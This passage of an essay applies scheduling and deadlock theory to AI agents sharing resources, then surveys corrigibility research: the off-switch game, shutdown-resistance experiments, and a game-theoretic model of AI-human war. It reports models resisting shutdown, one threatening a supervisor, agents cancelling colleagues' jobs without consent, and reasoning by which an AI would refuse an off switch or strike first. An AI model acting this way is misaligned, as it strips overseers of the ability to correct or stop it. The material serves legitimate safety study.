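According to a Texas House committee's analysis, the bill protects residential customers by making large users share the burden of forced cuts. This is weaker protection than cutting large users first. The rule for new high-voltage customers applies when forced cuts are already under way, so some homes may lose power too.

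That rule exempts certain critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The gas exemption guards against something close to a circular wait. Many power stations burn gas, and the equipment that supplies it may need electricity, so cutting off that equipment to save power could leave the grid with even less. The rule has no separate exemption based on what a data centre's computers are doing, although a hospital or emergency service might depend on them.

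Utility Dive's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) describes an early test of the law. The developer Crusoe wanted to build a second AI data centre beside a wind farm. It would use 260 megawatts, bringing the total for the two centres to about 525, roughly twice the farm's capacity of 265.5. Crusoe and the company that would operate the site argued that shutting down the whole site was disproportionate, because cutting off the first data centre would already match the wind farm's output.

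The Public Utility Commission of Texas rejected this argument in July 2026. It reasoned that the first data centre was cut off to make the farm's power available to the grid, and that leaving the second running would defeat that purpose. The new data centre must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, and a physical circuit breaker can disconnect it if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when possible.

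A data centre loses much less if it is warned before its power is cut. If a program training a model saves its state every two hours, a sudden cut wastes an hour of work on average. With 30 minutes' warning, the operator can save first and lose little except the time without power. A service that answers users' questions has less to save, but its operator can use the warning to send new requests elsewhere. The breaker lets the grid cut power without the data centre's cooperation, which is an advantage with any claimant that may refuse to give way.

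The owner bears the cost of these cuts, and the July order bars the data centre from earning money for them through programmes that pay customers to reduce demand. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that such a site now essentially needs enough backup power to run off the grid for a meaningful time, though Talley called this an "untested assumption". A power industry association and a gas producer argued that the rules could discourage similar projects. The commission's order did not respond to them, and its staff had argued that they had no legal standing in the case.

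There is a reasonable case for not paying data centres when their power is cut. If every cut earned money, a data centre would have less reason to install backup power, and other customers might end up paying it to give back electricity that the grid could never reliably spare. But because unpaid cuts cost the grid operator nothing, it has little financial reason to use them sparingly. The backup rule partly deals with this by requiring ERCOT to first use the services it pays for.

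Much of the system is still being worked out. A framework approved in June 2026 gives large customers a way to connect if they let ERCOT cut their use when local power lines are overloaded, according to the American Public Power Association. In August, the governor paused new data centre connections while the state audited a queue of requests totalling 474 gigawatts. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission adopted connection standards in September but dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed. ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) invited companies to discuss draft procedures for cutting large customers' use on 6 October, before ERCOT formally filed them. The procedures cover sites with backup generators and sites beside power plants.

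PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has proposed a different order of cuts. Utilities would have to bring enough new generating capacity to match the peak demand of their new large customers. According to the American Public Power Association, areas that failed to do so would have to reduce demand in an emergency before PJM called on customers it pays to cut back. In Texas, the backup rule takes effect only after ERCOT has used the paid services. PJM's version puts more of the burden on areas that add demand without adding supply and gives utilities a reason to prevent the shortage.

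## Deciding who gives way and how often

A system that can take a resource back still needs a rule for choosing who loses it. If it always interrupts the claimant that is least disruptive to interrupt, the same agent may lose every conflict and never finish. The rule therefore also has to limit how often a claimant can lose.

### Wait-die and wound-wait

The two best-known rules use age to decide which claimant gives way. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis published them in 1978 in a paper on databases, republished in 2009 as *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database System*. The system gives each claimant a timestamp when that claimant starts, and applies the rule whenever one claimant requests something that another holds.

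| Rule | An older claimant wants what a younger one holds | A younger claimant wants what an older one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older one waits | The younger one releases everything and restarts |
| Wound-wait | The younger one releases everything and restarts | The younger one waits |

Suppose a developer starts at 9:00 and takes the company's test server, and an agent starts at 9:30 and locks the orders table. Each will need what the other has. Under wait-die, the developer may wait for the lock, but when the agent asks for the server, it has to release the lock and start again. Under wound-wait, the agent may wait for the server, but when the developer asks for the lock, the system takes it from the agent and restarts the agent. Both rules let the developer finish first, but wait-die restarts the agent when the agent makes a request, and wound-wait restarts it when the developer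 does.

Neither rule allows a loop. Under wait-die, as the lecture notes *Distributed Transactions* explain, a claimant waits only for younger ones, so a claimant in a loop would have to be older than itself. Under wound-wait, a claimant waits only for older ones, which rules out loops in the same way. Taking resources in a fixed order also makes waits run in only one direction, but here the order is among the claimants instead of the resources.

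Ordering the claimants leaves them free to request resources in any sequence, which is why Linux uses both rules. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design*, a graphics job may need to lock many areas of memory, and the program issuing the graphics commands determines the order of those areas, so the kernel cannot impose one. An agent that discovers which resources it needs as it works presents the same difficulty.

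*Database Management Systems*, by Ramakrishnan and Gehrke, specifies that the loser must keep its original timestamp when it restarts. If it got a new one, it would again be the youngest claimant and could keep losing to everyone who had started in the meantime. Keeping the original means that no later arrival can outrank it. As the claimants ahead of it finish, it eventually becomes the oldest, and no one can make it restart.

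Wait-die can still waste a lot of work. If the agent needs four minutes to get from its starting point to the request for the server, and the developer keeps the server for another 20, the agent could restart about five times before the server is free. Under wound-wait, it would wait instead. Linux reduces the waste by having the loser release everything and then wait for the contested lock before it takes any others, which is safe because a claimant that holds nothing can't block anyone. According to the Linux kernel documentation, wound-wait usually causes fewer restarts, though each takes more work to recover from. The documentation recommends it when few claimants compete at once. Wound-wait looks like the better choice for agents, because their restarts waste a lot of work even when a partial rollback saves some of it.

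In Linux's version of wound-wait, a younger claimant that has to give way carries on until it next needs a lock that another claimant holds. If it needs no more locks, it finishes, which saves work. But an agent told to "keep the orders table well organised" may need no more locks and never finish, and the older claimant would then wait forever. With such agents, the system has to take the lock away at once or set a time limit.

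Goal-directed claimants could also exploit a rule based on age. An agent might open tasks early to collect old timestamps, or keep one task open for months and win every dispute. The system should therefore issue each timestamp for a single task, only at that task's first real request, and withdraw it when the task ends or overruns.

### Should people always come first?

A simpler rule for an office is that an agent always gives way to a person in a conflict. This rule also prevents loops, provided that conflicts between two people or two agents are settled by age. But it no longer guarantees against starvation, because new people can keep arriving and they all outrank the agent.

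A calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose an agent's job needs T minutes on a server without interruption, people arrive at random every m minutes on average, and each arrival sends the agent back to the beginning. On average, the agent will use the server for

m(e^(T/m) − 1)

minutes before it finishes, not counting the time people spend on it. If someone arrives every 20 minutes, a ten-minute job takes about 13 minutes of server time and a 40-minute job takes 128. A two-hour job takes about 134 hours. Saving progress makes the problem much smaller, but not all work can resume from a save.

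When an agent is starved, a person is usually waiting too. If an agent is preparing the payroll and an engineer wants the same server to compare two shades of blue on a web page, a "people first" rule puts the engineer ahead of everyone expecting to be paid.

The rule also gives users a reason to pass off an agent's request as their own. An engineer can let an agent use a personal login, or paste in commands that the agent wrote. Users who label their agents honestly then lose conflicts to users who don't. The logs also become less useful for investigating deadlocks and auditing agents, because they no longer show which requests came from agents.

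Giving people a head start would avoid most of this. If the system dates each person's timestamp an hour early, a person outranks any agent that started less than an hour before them, but not one that has been trying for longer. Only people who arrive within an hour of an agent's start can overtake it, and disguising an agent as a person gains it an hour at most. Timestamps still never change, so the proof against loops holds. The effect is the same as *ageing*, the usual remedy for starvation, in which a claimant's priority rises as it waits.

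Another remedy is to cap how many times a claimant must give way. For example, a claimant that has given way twice could be exempt until it finishes. Two exempt claimants may still block each other, so the cap needs age as a tie-breaker.

### When an urgent claimant waits for a minor one

A sound ranking can fail if it governs only some of the resources. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, give an example with three jobs on one processor. J3, the least important, locks some shared data. J1, the most important, interrupts J3, then needs the same data and has to wait. J1 should have to wait only until J3 finishes with the data. But J2, which is of middling importance and doesn't need the data, can interrupt J3. J1 then has to wait for J2 and any other middling jobs that arrive, however long they take.

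This is *priority inversion*, in which a more important job waits for a less important one. It isn't a deadlock, because J2 isn't waiting for another job, but J1 could still wait indefinitely.

To prevent this, the system gives J3 the priority of J1 until J3 releases the data, so J2 can no longer interrupt it. The same rule applies along a chain. If J1 waits for J2 and J2 waits for J3, J3 runs at J1's priority. Sha and colleagues prove that under this rule, each less important job can delay J1 at most once, and each lock can cause at most one delay. With four locks and three less important jobs, J1 therefore waits at most three times.

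Lending priority does not by itself prevent deadlock. J2 can lock one item, J1 can interrupt J2 and lock another, and each can then request the item the other holds. Sha and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, which prevents deadlocks and limits J1 to a single wait.

The best-known case of priority inversion happened on Mars Pathfinder, a NASA spacecraft whose computer kept resetting after it landed on Mars in 1997. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explains in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997) that a minor task collecting weather data held a lock that a much more important task needed to distribute data from the instruments. Several medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running. Another task checked eight times a second whether the distribution had finished, and the computer reset if it had not. The resets lost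 none of the data already collected, but each one pushed the rest of that day's activities to the next day.

The team reproduced the fault in a laboratory in under 18 hours. The operating system already had an option to lend priority, but its maker had left it off for that type of lock to improve performance. After testing how the option affected the rest of the software, the team turned it on from Earth, and the resets stopped. Reeves says that the engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They had tested with the highest data rates they expected, but the actual rates were higher.

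A person waiting for an agent can face the same problem. Suppose a company's website is down and a developer needs the orders table to repair it. A low-priority agent has locked the table and needs five more minutes of work from its language model to finish. Thirty medium-priority agents are using the company's whole allowance of model requests, so the developer is in effect waiting for them too, even though none of them has anything the developer needs. If the agent with the lock borrows the developer's priority, the developer gets the table in about five minutes.

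The priority lent to the agent should also apply to any human decision it is waiting for. If the agent needs a manager to approve its change, its request should move to the top of the manager's queue, with a note that the website is down. Otherwise the developer may have to wait while the manager works through a dozen routine approvals. This works only if the system records when an agent is waiting for a person's decision.

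Unlike a conventional program, an agent might find more work worth doing while it is borrowing the developer's priority. It should therefore keep that priority only for the steps needed to release the lock, and only for a limited time, after which the system takes the lock back.

Taking the lock immediately is sometimes better. If undoing the agent's change takes two minutes, preemption saves the developer three minutes, but the agent might lose 20 minutes of work. That could be worth it when a website is losing orders every minute, but not for a routine update. If urgent and minor work keep competing for the same lock, it would be better to find a way for them not to share it.

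### One agent each, or one for everybody

In the cases so far, somebody has always ranked the claimants or at least recorded when they started, but often nobody has done either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several users each send an agent to a shared resource and leave the agents to resolve conflicts themselves. It compared teams, in which each agent serves one user, with a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users. The tests covered up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and 74 of the scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

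The table shows the results for two Claude models. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of code changes accepted before a deadline, as a share of the best plan | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
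| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.6% / 70.2% | 59.6% / 44.8% |
| Group orders and bookings | Orders that honour one user's particular request | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

These conflicts are closer to scarcity than to deadlock, because there isn't enough of the resource for everyone, whatever order they use it in. Someone has to decide who goes without, and the teams were bad at making that decision.

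In the first setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens. In one four-person scenario, Nadia has 40 tests that will determine whether a product launches. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones matter less. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large job that could wait until Friday. Together they want 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

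An equal split would give each researcher 25 million. That is enough for 13 of Nadia's tests, four of Viktor's experiments and 13 of Omar's checks, but not for all of Rosa's job. Putting Nadia first and Viktor second would complete all 40 of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments.

Doing nothing is worse than either. Every job starts automatically within about 25 minutes, so unless some agent stops a few of them, they all use up tokens and many never finish. Yet the share of agents that acted fell as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, and with GPT-5.6-sol, from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues link the lower scores of larger teams to this inaction, to late starts and above all to tokens spent on unfinished jobs. Teams that could not exchange messages did even worse, with 7% of the best possible score for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet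 5.

The tools let any agent cancel any job. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled a colleague's job or cut it to nothing without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Agents running on Sonnet 5 did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and those running on Opus 5 never did.

Runs with this kind of interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense when the budget covers about a third of the demand, because a good result requires someone to stop many jobs. An agent that killed Omar's checks without permission may have been doing what a sensible rule would have required.

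The higher scores don't justify letting agents interfere freely, because the comparison doesn't show that interference caused them, and they don't measure whether the person who lost a job had any say. Even if an agent is right about Omar's checks, it may be wrong about the next job it kills. The count of interference is also uncertain, because another language model judged whether there had been consent and nobody compared its judgments with people's.

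### What a lead, a stated order and a displacement rule changed

Paliskara and colleagues next gave the budget teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat teams without one at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the instructions also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value and to treat giving someone nothing as a normal outcome, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator too.

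That last comparison isn't quite fair to the coordinator. Every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". The success of leads that could only advise is more informative, because it shows that those teams had needed someone whose job was to choose more than they had needed the power to enforce a choice.

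A lead can also make things worse. In the merge queue, four users each want their correction to a program accepted before a release, and every correction has to pass tests on shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the tests take 130 minutes but the only machine is available for 105, so the best plan drops one correction. Teams reached 65% of the best result with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without further guidance reduced these figures to 38% and 44%.

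A stated order of priority helped much more. When the agents knew which corrections the release manager considered most important, Opus 5 reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 reached only 67%, but 95% when the agents were also told to drop the last correction on the list immediately. That instruction reduced Opus 5's result to 83%. With only four or five runs of each version, the differences between models may be partly chance. Still, a list from someone with the authority to write it is an easy remedy, and it seems to work best when it also determines whose correction is dropped.

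The clinic already had a rule about who should give way. Its calendar is full, so an agent can fit in a patient who needs to be seen today only by moving someone's routine appointment. A memo tells every agent to decide by medical need, "never for whoever pushes hardest, and never twice to the same patient". The last condition limits how often any one patient can lose an appointment. A patient who does lose one is entitled to the next suitable appointment, a phone call and an honest reason.

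The agents often failed to apply the rule. Opus 5's agents tended to book urgent patients for a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5's agents offered alternatives such as a waiting list or advice on self-care. Sometimes the relevant facts were split between agents. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man on a blood thinner calls to move next week's blood test, and his daughter mentions to another agent that he has just started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. But for 80% of the patients Opus 5 missed in scenarios of this kind, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

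More detailed instructions raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. They told agents to look for a routine appointment to move before offering an urgent patient anything else, to act on news from relatives, and to book the patient before ending the call. Both improved rates are above the coordinator's, although the coordinator did not receive these instructions. A rule that lets an agent displace someone may have little effect until the agent also has a procedure for doing it.

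The group orders failed for another reason. The agent placing the order often acted on out-of-date information (a stale read), and putting someone in charge doesn't fix that. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner order. Darius, who can't eat gluten, has asked the others not to spend the budget on a special meal for him, because two side dishes will do. Messages about requests like this nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but it had received them before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When failed orders were rerun without changes, Opus 5 honoured the request 45.5% of the time. Letting only a lead place the order barely changed this, at 47.4%, while blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

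A single agent for everyone is often the simplest arrangement, but it isn't always possible. Users from different companies may not accept a shared agent because it would see everyone's private information. The coordinator may also have looked somewhat better than it would elsewhere, because Paliskara and colleagues chose clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent had handled well in screening.

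### Bidding for a turn

An auction ranks claimants without anyone having to judge whose work matters most. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents can spend on shared resources such as computing power or a place at the front of a queue. A user who cares more about one request bids more for it and has less left for other requests.

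Agents could also pay each other to give way. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One yields in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Unlike the rules based on age or rank, payment gives an agent a reason to release a resource voluntarily.

Auctions can reduce starvation too. If users receive new credits regularly and losing bidders keep theirs, someone who loses today can bid more tomorrow. But separate auctions can create a deadlock if one agent wins the server, another wins the lock, and each needs both. Agents should therefore be able to bid for everything they need as a single bundle.

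The proposed standard of fairness is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *envy test*. An outcome passes if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. In the token budget example, Rosa would probably save her credits for Friday, and Omar might save his too. If Nadia and Viktor then spent all of theirs, each would get 50 million tokens, enough for 27 of Nadia's tests and nine of Viktor's experiments. That uses the budget better than an equal split among four, but it still leaves 13 launch tests undone, because equal credits measure how much users want something relative to their other wishes, not how much it matters to the company.

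Equal credits may not give users equal chances either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the resources it wins, and cite early evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who have no agent, or don't want one bidding for them, are left out unless someone provides for them separately. Credits also have to belong to users rather than agents, or a user could get more credits by starting more agents.

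These problems matter more when agents are bidding for a medical appointment than for an hour of computing time. A person's claim to a blood test he needs today doesn't depend on how well his agent bids or whether he has already spent his credits. For needs like this, a stated order of priority is fairer, and an auction could then divide whatever is left.

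## When an agent may refuse to give way

A priority order determines who should give up a resource, but it doesn't make them do so. A database can cancel a lock, and a circuit breaker can disconnect a data centre, because whatever is using the resource can't stop them. An agent with enough access or skill might be able to. People can then try to build agents that accept being overruled, or look for terms that both sides will keep without enforcement.

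### The off-switch game

*Corrigibility* is an agent's readiness to let people correct it, stop it or take resources from it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to be corrigible. In their model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much good the action would do the person it serves. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

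Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

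But people make mistakes. If the person blocks a good action or allows a bad one at rate e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The same sum gives a general rule for an agent that thinks the action is more likely good than bad. If p is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better while

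e < 1 − p

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 95% sure its action is good will defer to a person who errs less than 5% of the time. An agent that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses something if the judge ever errs.

Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that overestimates its own judgement will treat a competent adult the same way.

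Whether an agent should defer depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. If an agent has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so it should defer to anyone whose error rate e is below about 34%. Delay makes deferring less worthwhile. In the first example, if waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by 1, the agent defers only while e is below 0.3. Even a well-meaning agent therefore has two reasons not to ask an overloaded reviewer who answers late and carelessly.

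The model assumes that the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 (half of 2), and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The model also assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the person. An agent with its own goal gets no such benefit from learning what the person would prefer.

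That second assumption is harder to justify for preemption. When an administrator takes a server from an agent because another team needs it more, the decision isn't evidence that the agent's job was bad for its user, so an agent that considers only its user's interests has no reason to give way. The result applies to preemption only if the agent also gives weight to the interests of whoever is waiting, or accepts the administrator's ranking as part of what its user wants.

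Designers could try to make agents less sure of themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes agents achieve less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. Suppose 95% of an agent's actions are good, but its designers have made it believe that only 60% are. If it defers to a person who errs 10% of the time, it achieves 8.5 on average, instead of the 9 it would have achieved by acting at once. Keeping the off switch may be worth that loss, but someone has to be willing to accept it.

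They also concede that in their model the person is the agent's only source of information about what is good. An agent that could find out for itself might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. It would get the full 6, but nobody could stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, arguing that the patterns in the original are usually unrealistic. An agent may still fail to meet these more general conditions for deferring.

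### Indifference, interruption and the length of a run

Soares and colleagues had set a broader aim in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they wanted an agent that would:

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
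- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

One approach is to adjust the agent's goal so that it has no preference about being switched off. In a simplified case, if finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent and being stopped is worth 0, a bonus of 10 for being stopped makes the two equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this achieves indifference at best. In the simplified case, a bonus of 9 would leave the agent a reason to disable the switch, and a bonus of 11 would give it a reason to get itself stopped. With a bonus of exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken switch.

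Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how interruptions can distort what an agent learns. If an administrator takes a server from an agent every afternoon, the agent may learn to avoid the administrator instead of learning to do its job well. Orseau and Armstrong proved that certain learning methods avoid this problem if interruptions stay within certain frequency limits. The agent still learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody interfered.

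Orseau and Armstrong's result would be useful on any system that routinely preempts its claimants. But it concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as complementary to their own question of whether the best behaviour includes allowing interruptions. An agent may understand what a switch does before anyone has used it, as a language model can from its training text. The proof does not show that such an agent will leave the switch alone.

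The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) starts from a theorem about an agent that can influence the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome it expects from being shut down. The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of them standard conditions of rational choice. Thorstad disputes one of them, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it tampered with the button.

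Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the trouble. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a good eight-hour run to a bad one, but would have no preference between any eight-hour run and any two-hour run. It would therefore have no reason to work for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues (2026), who include Thornley, trained agents in small grid games to behave this way. They scored each agent on how well it collected coins in the time it had and how evenly it spread its choices over the possible lengths. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

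Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. In one of these games, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent tends to press the button because it can then collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, which doesn't lower its usefulness score because each run is compared only with others of the same length. If the short game offered one coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average about 50 coins and the ordinary agent about 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense.

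This training has a further gap when resources are shared. Ending an agent's run early shortens it, but taking away a lock may not. The agent may prefer an eight-hour run with the lock to an eight-hour run without it, because the two are the same length, and so have a reason to defend the lock. It could therefore accept shutdown and still resist preemption.

Thorstad also doubts that designers need to go so far. A dog that would rather eat something foul from the pavement may still drop it when told to, because what it prefers depends on whether anyone has asked. A request can also change an agent's beliefs, since people who urgently ask a system to stop probably know of some danger. This argument is strongest for the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind. A request to release the orders table isn't evidence of danger, so compliance depends on whether the agent cares about doing what people ask.

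### What happened when researchers tried to stop models

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested language models, which were not built to any of these designs. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

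An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. When the model was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

A rival explanation involves no wish to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems and warned that something would interrupt them, so they may have taken the interruption for an obstacle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this on three leading models by making the instructions clearer. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them for good.

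That last result is hard to explain as self-preservation, because a model trying to survive should have resisted more when it learned that the shutdown was permanent. The explanation would help a model that was trying to work out which instruction took priority.

In another test, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Claude 4 in an office scenario, where it threatened a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Ambiguity explains this result less well, because a threat is not a plausible reading of an unclear order. But the scenario was fictional, and Thorstad concludes only that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some circumstances. Thorstad is similarly cautious about the mathematics test, which was a single task with no risk of significant harm to anyone. Most of the 13 models in that test gave little cause for concern.

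All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently, but the ambiguity is likely to remain. An agent told to finish a report, and then told that it is about to lose the server it is using, has the same pair of instructions as the models in the mathematics test. If it resists, the person waiting for the server is delayed equally whether the agent wants to survive or has misread its orders. The experiments suggest a simple precaution, which is to explain in the agent's standing instructions that a request to return a resource takes priority over the task, how to comply, and why such requests happen.

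### Dividing a prize when nobody can enforce the deal

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers the case where none of this works and some AI systems can resist whatever people do to stop them. It applies a theory that political scientists use to explain wars. The paper is about systems well beyond an office agent, with broadly human-level abilities, goals that conflict with people's, and the skill to plan around an opponent. The theory treats each side as a single decision-maker, which is a large simplification for people and perhaps for AIs too.

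In this example, the AI side and people are contesting a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. If the AI side would win with probability 0.3, fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it, so it will accept any share of 20 or more. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to people, so they will concede up to 40. Any division that gives the AI side between 20 and 40 is better for both than a fight. Goldstein instead counts the cost as the fraction of the prize that the fight destroys. The figures then change, but the same reasoning applies.

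If both sides agree about the odds of winning, there is always some division they would both prefer to fighting, because fighting wastes resources. But they may disagree. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.6, it will demand at least 50, which is more than people will give. With these costs, a deal becomes impossible once the AI side's estimate of its chance is more than 0.2 above people's estimate of it. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs, because tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of victory, there would be no earlier conflicts to learn from, and both sides would have a reason to bluff.

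A second difficulty remains even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose they settle on 30 for the AI side, and everyone expects its chance of winning a fight to rise later from 0.3 to 0.8. Fighting will then be worth 70 to the AI side, so it will demand at least 70 and leave people with 30 at most. People therefore have little reason to rely on its promise today to accept 30. Fighting now is worth 60 to them, twice the most they can expect to keep if they wait. The AI side knows this too, and may strike first.

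Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would gain from a lasting agreement, but at least one can't believably promise to keep it. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the balance between people and AIs to shift in this way: models improve with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves.

People have less reason to fight early if they would gain a lot in the meantime by keeping the peace. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a prize of 100, and whoever wins a fight in the first round takes both prizes. Fighting at once is then worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to people. Peace could also bring them 130, but only if the AI side took nothing in the first round and only its minimum of 70 in the second. If the AI side took any more, people would do better to fight.

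A deal can also itself shift power. Suppose people offer the AI side 30 in return for accepting a reliable off switch, and the switch would cut its chance of winning a fight from 0.3 to 0.1. The AI side would then expect to gain nothing by fighting, so people could take back all 30 without provoking a fight. An AI that expected this would refuse the switch. For the same reason, Goldstein considers compromise unusually hard on off switches and on whether AIs may improve themselves.

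### Why deadlock theory has no such problem

Dijkstra's problem assumes that the banker and the customers keep their promises. If a process violates these conditions, the operating system can overrule it. The rules are fixed and come from outside the claimants.

In deadlock theory, a claimant's share also doesn't depend on its strength. A task holds two tape drives because the system granted them, and it can't get a third by threatening to damage the machine. So a safe state stays safe if only the claimants' expectations change. But a bargain between people and AIs can collapse without any new request or lost resource, just because one side now expects to be stronger next year.

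A wait-for graph drawn during a deadlock, when nobody can move, contains everything needed to find the loop. Such a graph can't show the cause of a commitment problem, because that cause lies in the future. Both sides can still move, and neither need be waiting for anything. Taking turns solves many deadlocks, but it makes a commitment problem worse if the side that goes second expects to find the other too strong to dislodge.

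Which of the two theories applies depends on preemption, that is, whether someone can take a resource from either side and make the decision stick. If someone can, the conflict is a scheduling problem; otherwise, each side's share depends on what it could win by fighting. Anthropic's three agents had no such authority available when they fought over which language one program should use, yet some models still nearly always reached a truce. But those agents were copies with equal powers, and none had reason to expect that it could soon overrule the others.

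### Making a deal last

The bargaining sums show what a remedy has to do. The AI side keeps to a deal as long as its share is at least what it could get by fighting:

share ≥ 100p − c

Suppose an agent and a group of people are dividing a resource worth 100, and the agent would lose 10 by fighting. If the agent gets a share of 30, it will keep to the deal until its chance of winning a fight passes 0.4, when it can expect more from fighting. If people concede 40, the most they would give today, the deal holds until that chance passes 0.5. The larger share makes the deal last longer, but the deal will still fail if the agent's chance of winning rises to 0.8.

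The most direct remedy is to slow the rise in p, and Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting AIs' ability to improve other AIs. If p never passes 0.5, the deal at 40 holds. People can impose a cap while they still control the systems. Later they would have to negotiate for it, and a cap is itself a deal about power. Better measurement would help people enforce a cap as well as resolve disagreements about the odds.

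Raising c, the AI side's cost of fighting, can also keep a deal in place. If fighting would cost the AI side 40 instead of 10, it would keep to a share of 40 even with a 0.8 chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that even an imperfect off switch can raise the expected cost of a conflict. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs far more than people. But with a cost of 40 and a 0.3 chance of winning, the AI side would accept a share of zero today. People would then be tempted to offer nothing, and that deal would fail as soon as the AI side's chance of winning passed 0.4.

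Their main proposal is to make peace worth more through trade. They argue that under current law, which treats AIs as their owners' property, people and AIs capable of serious resistance would face these payoffs:

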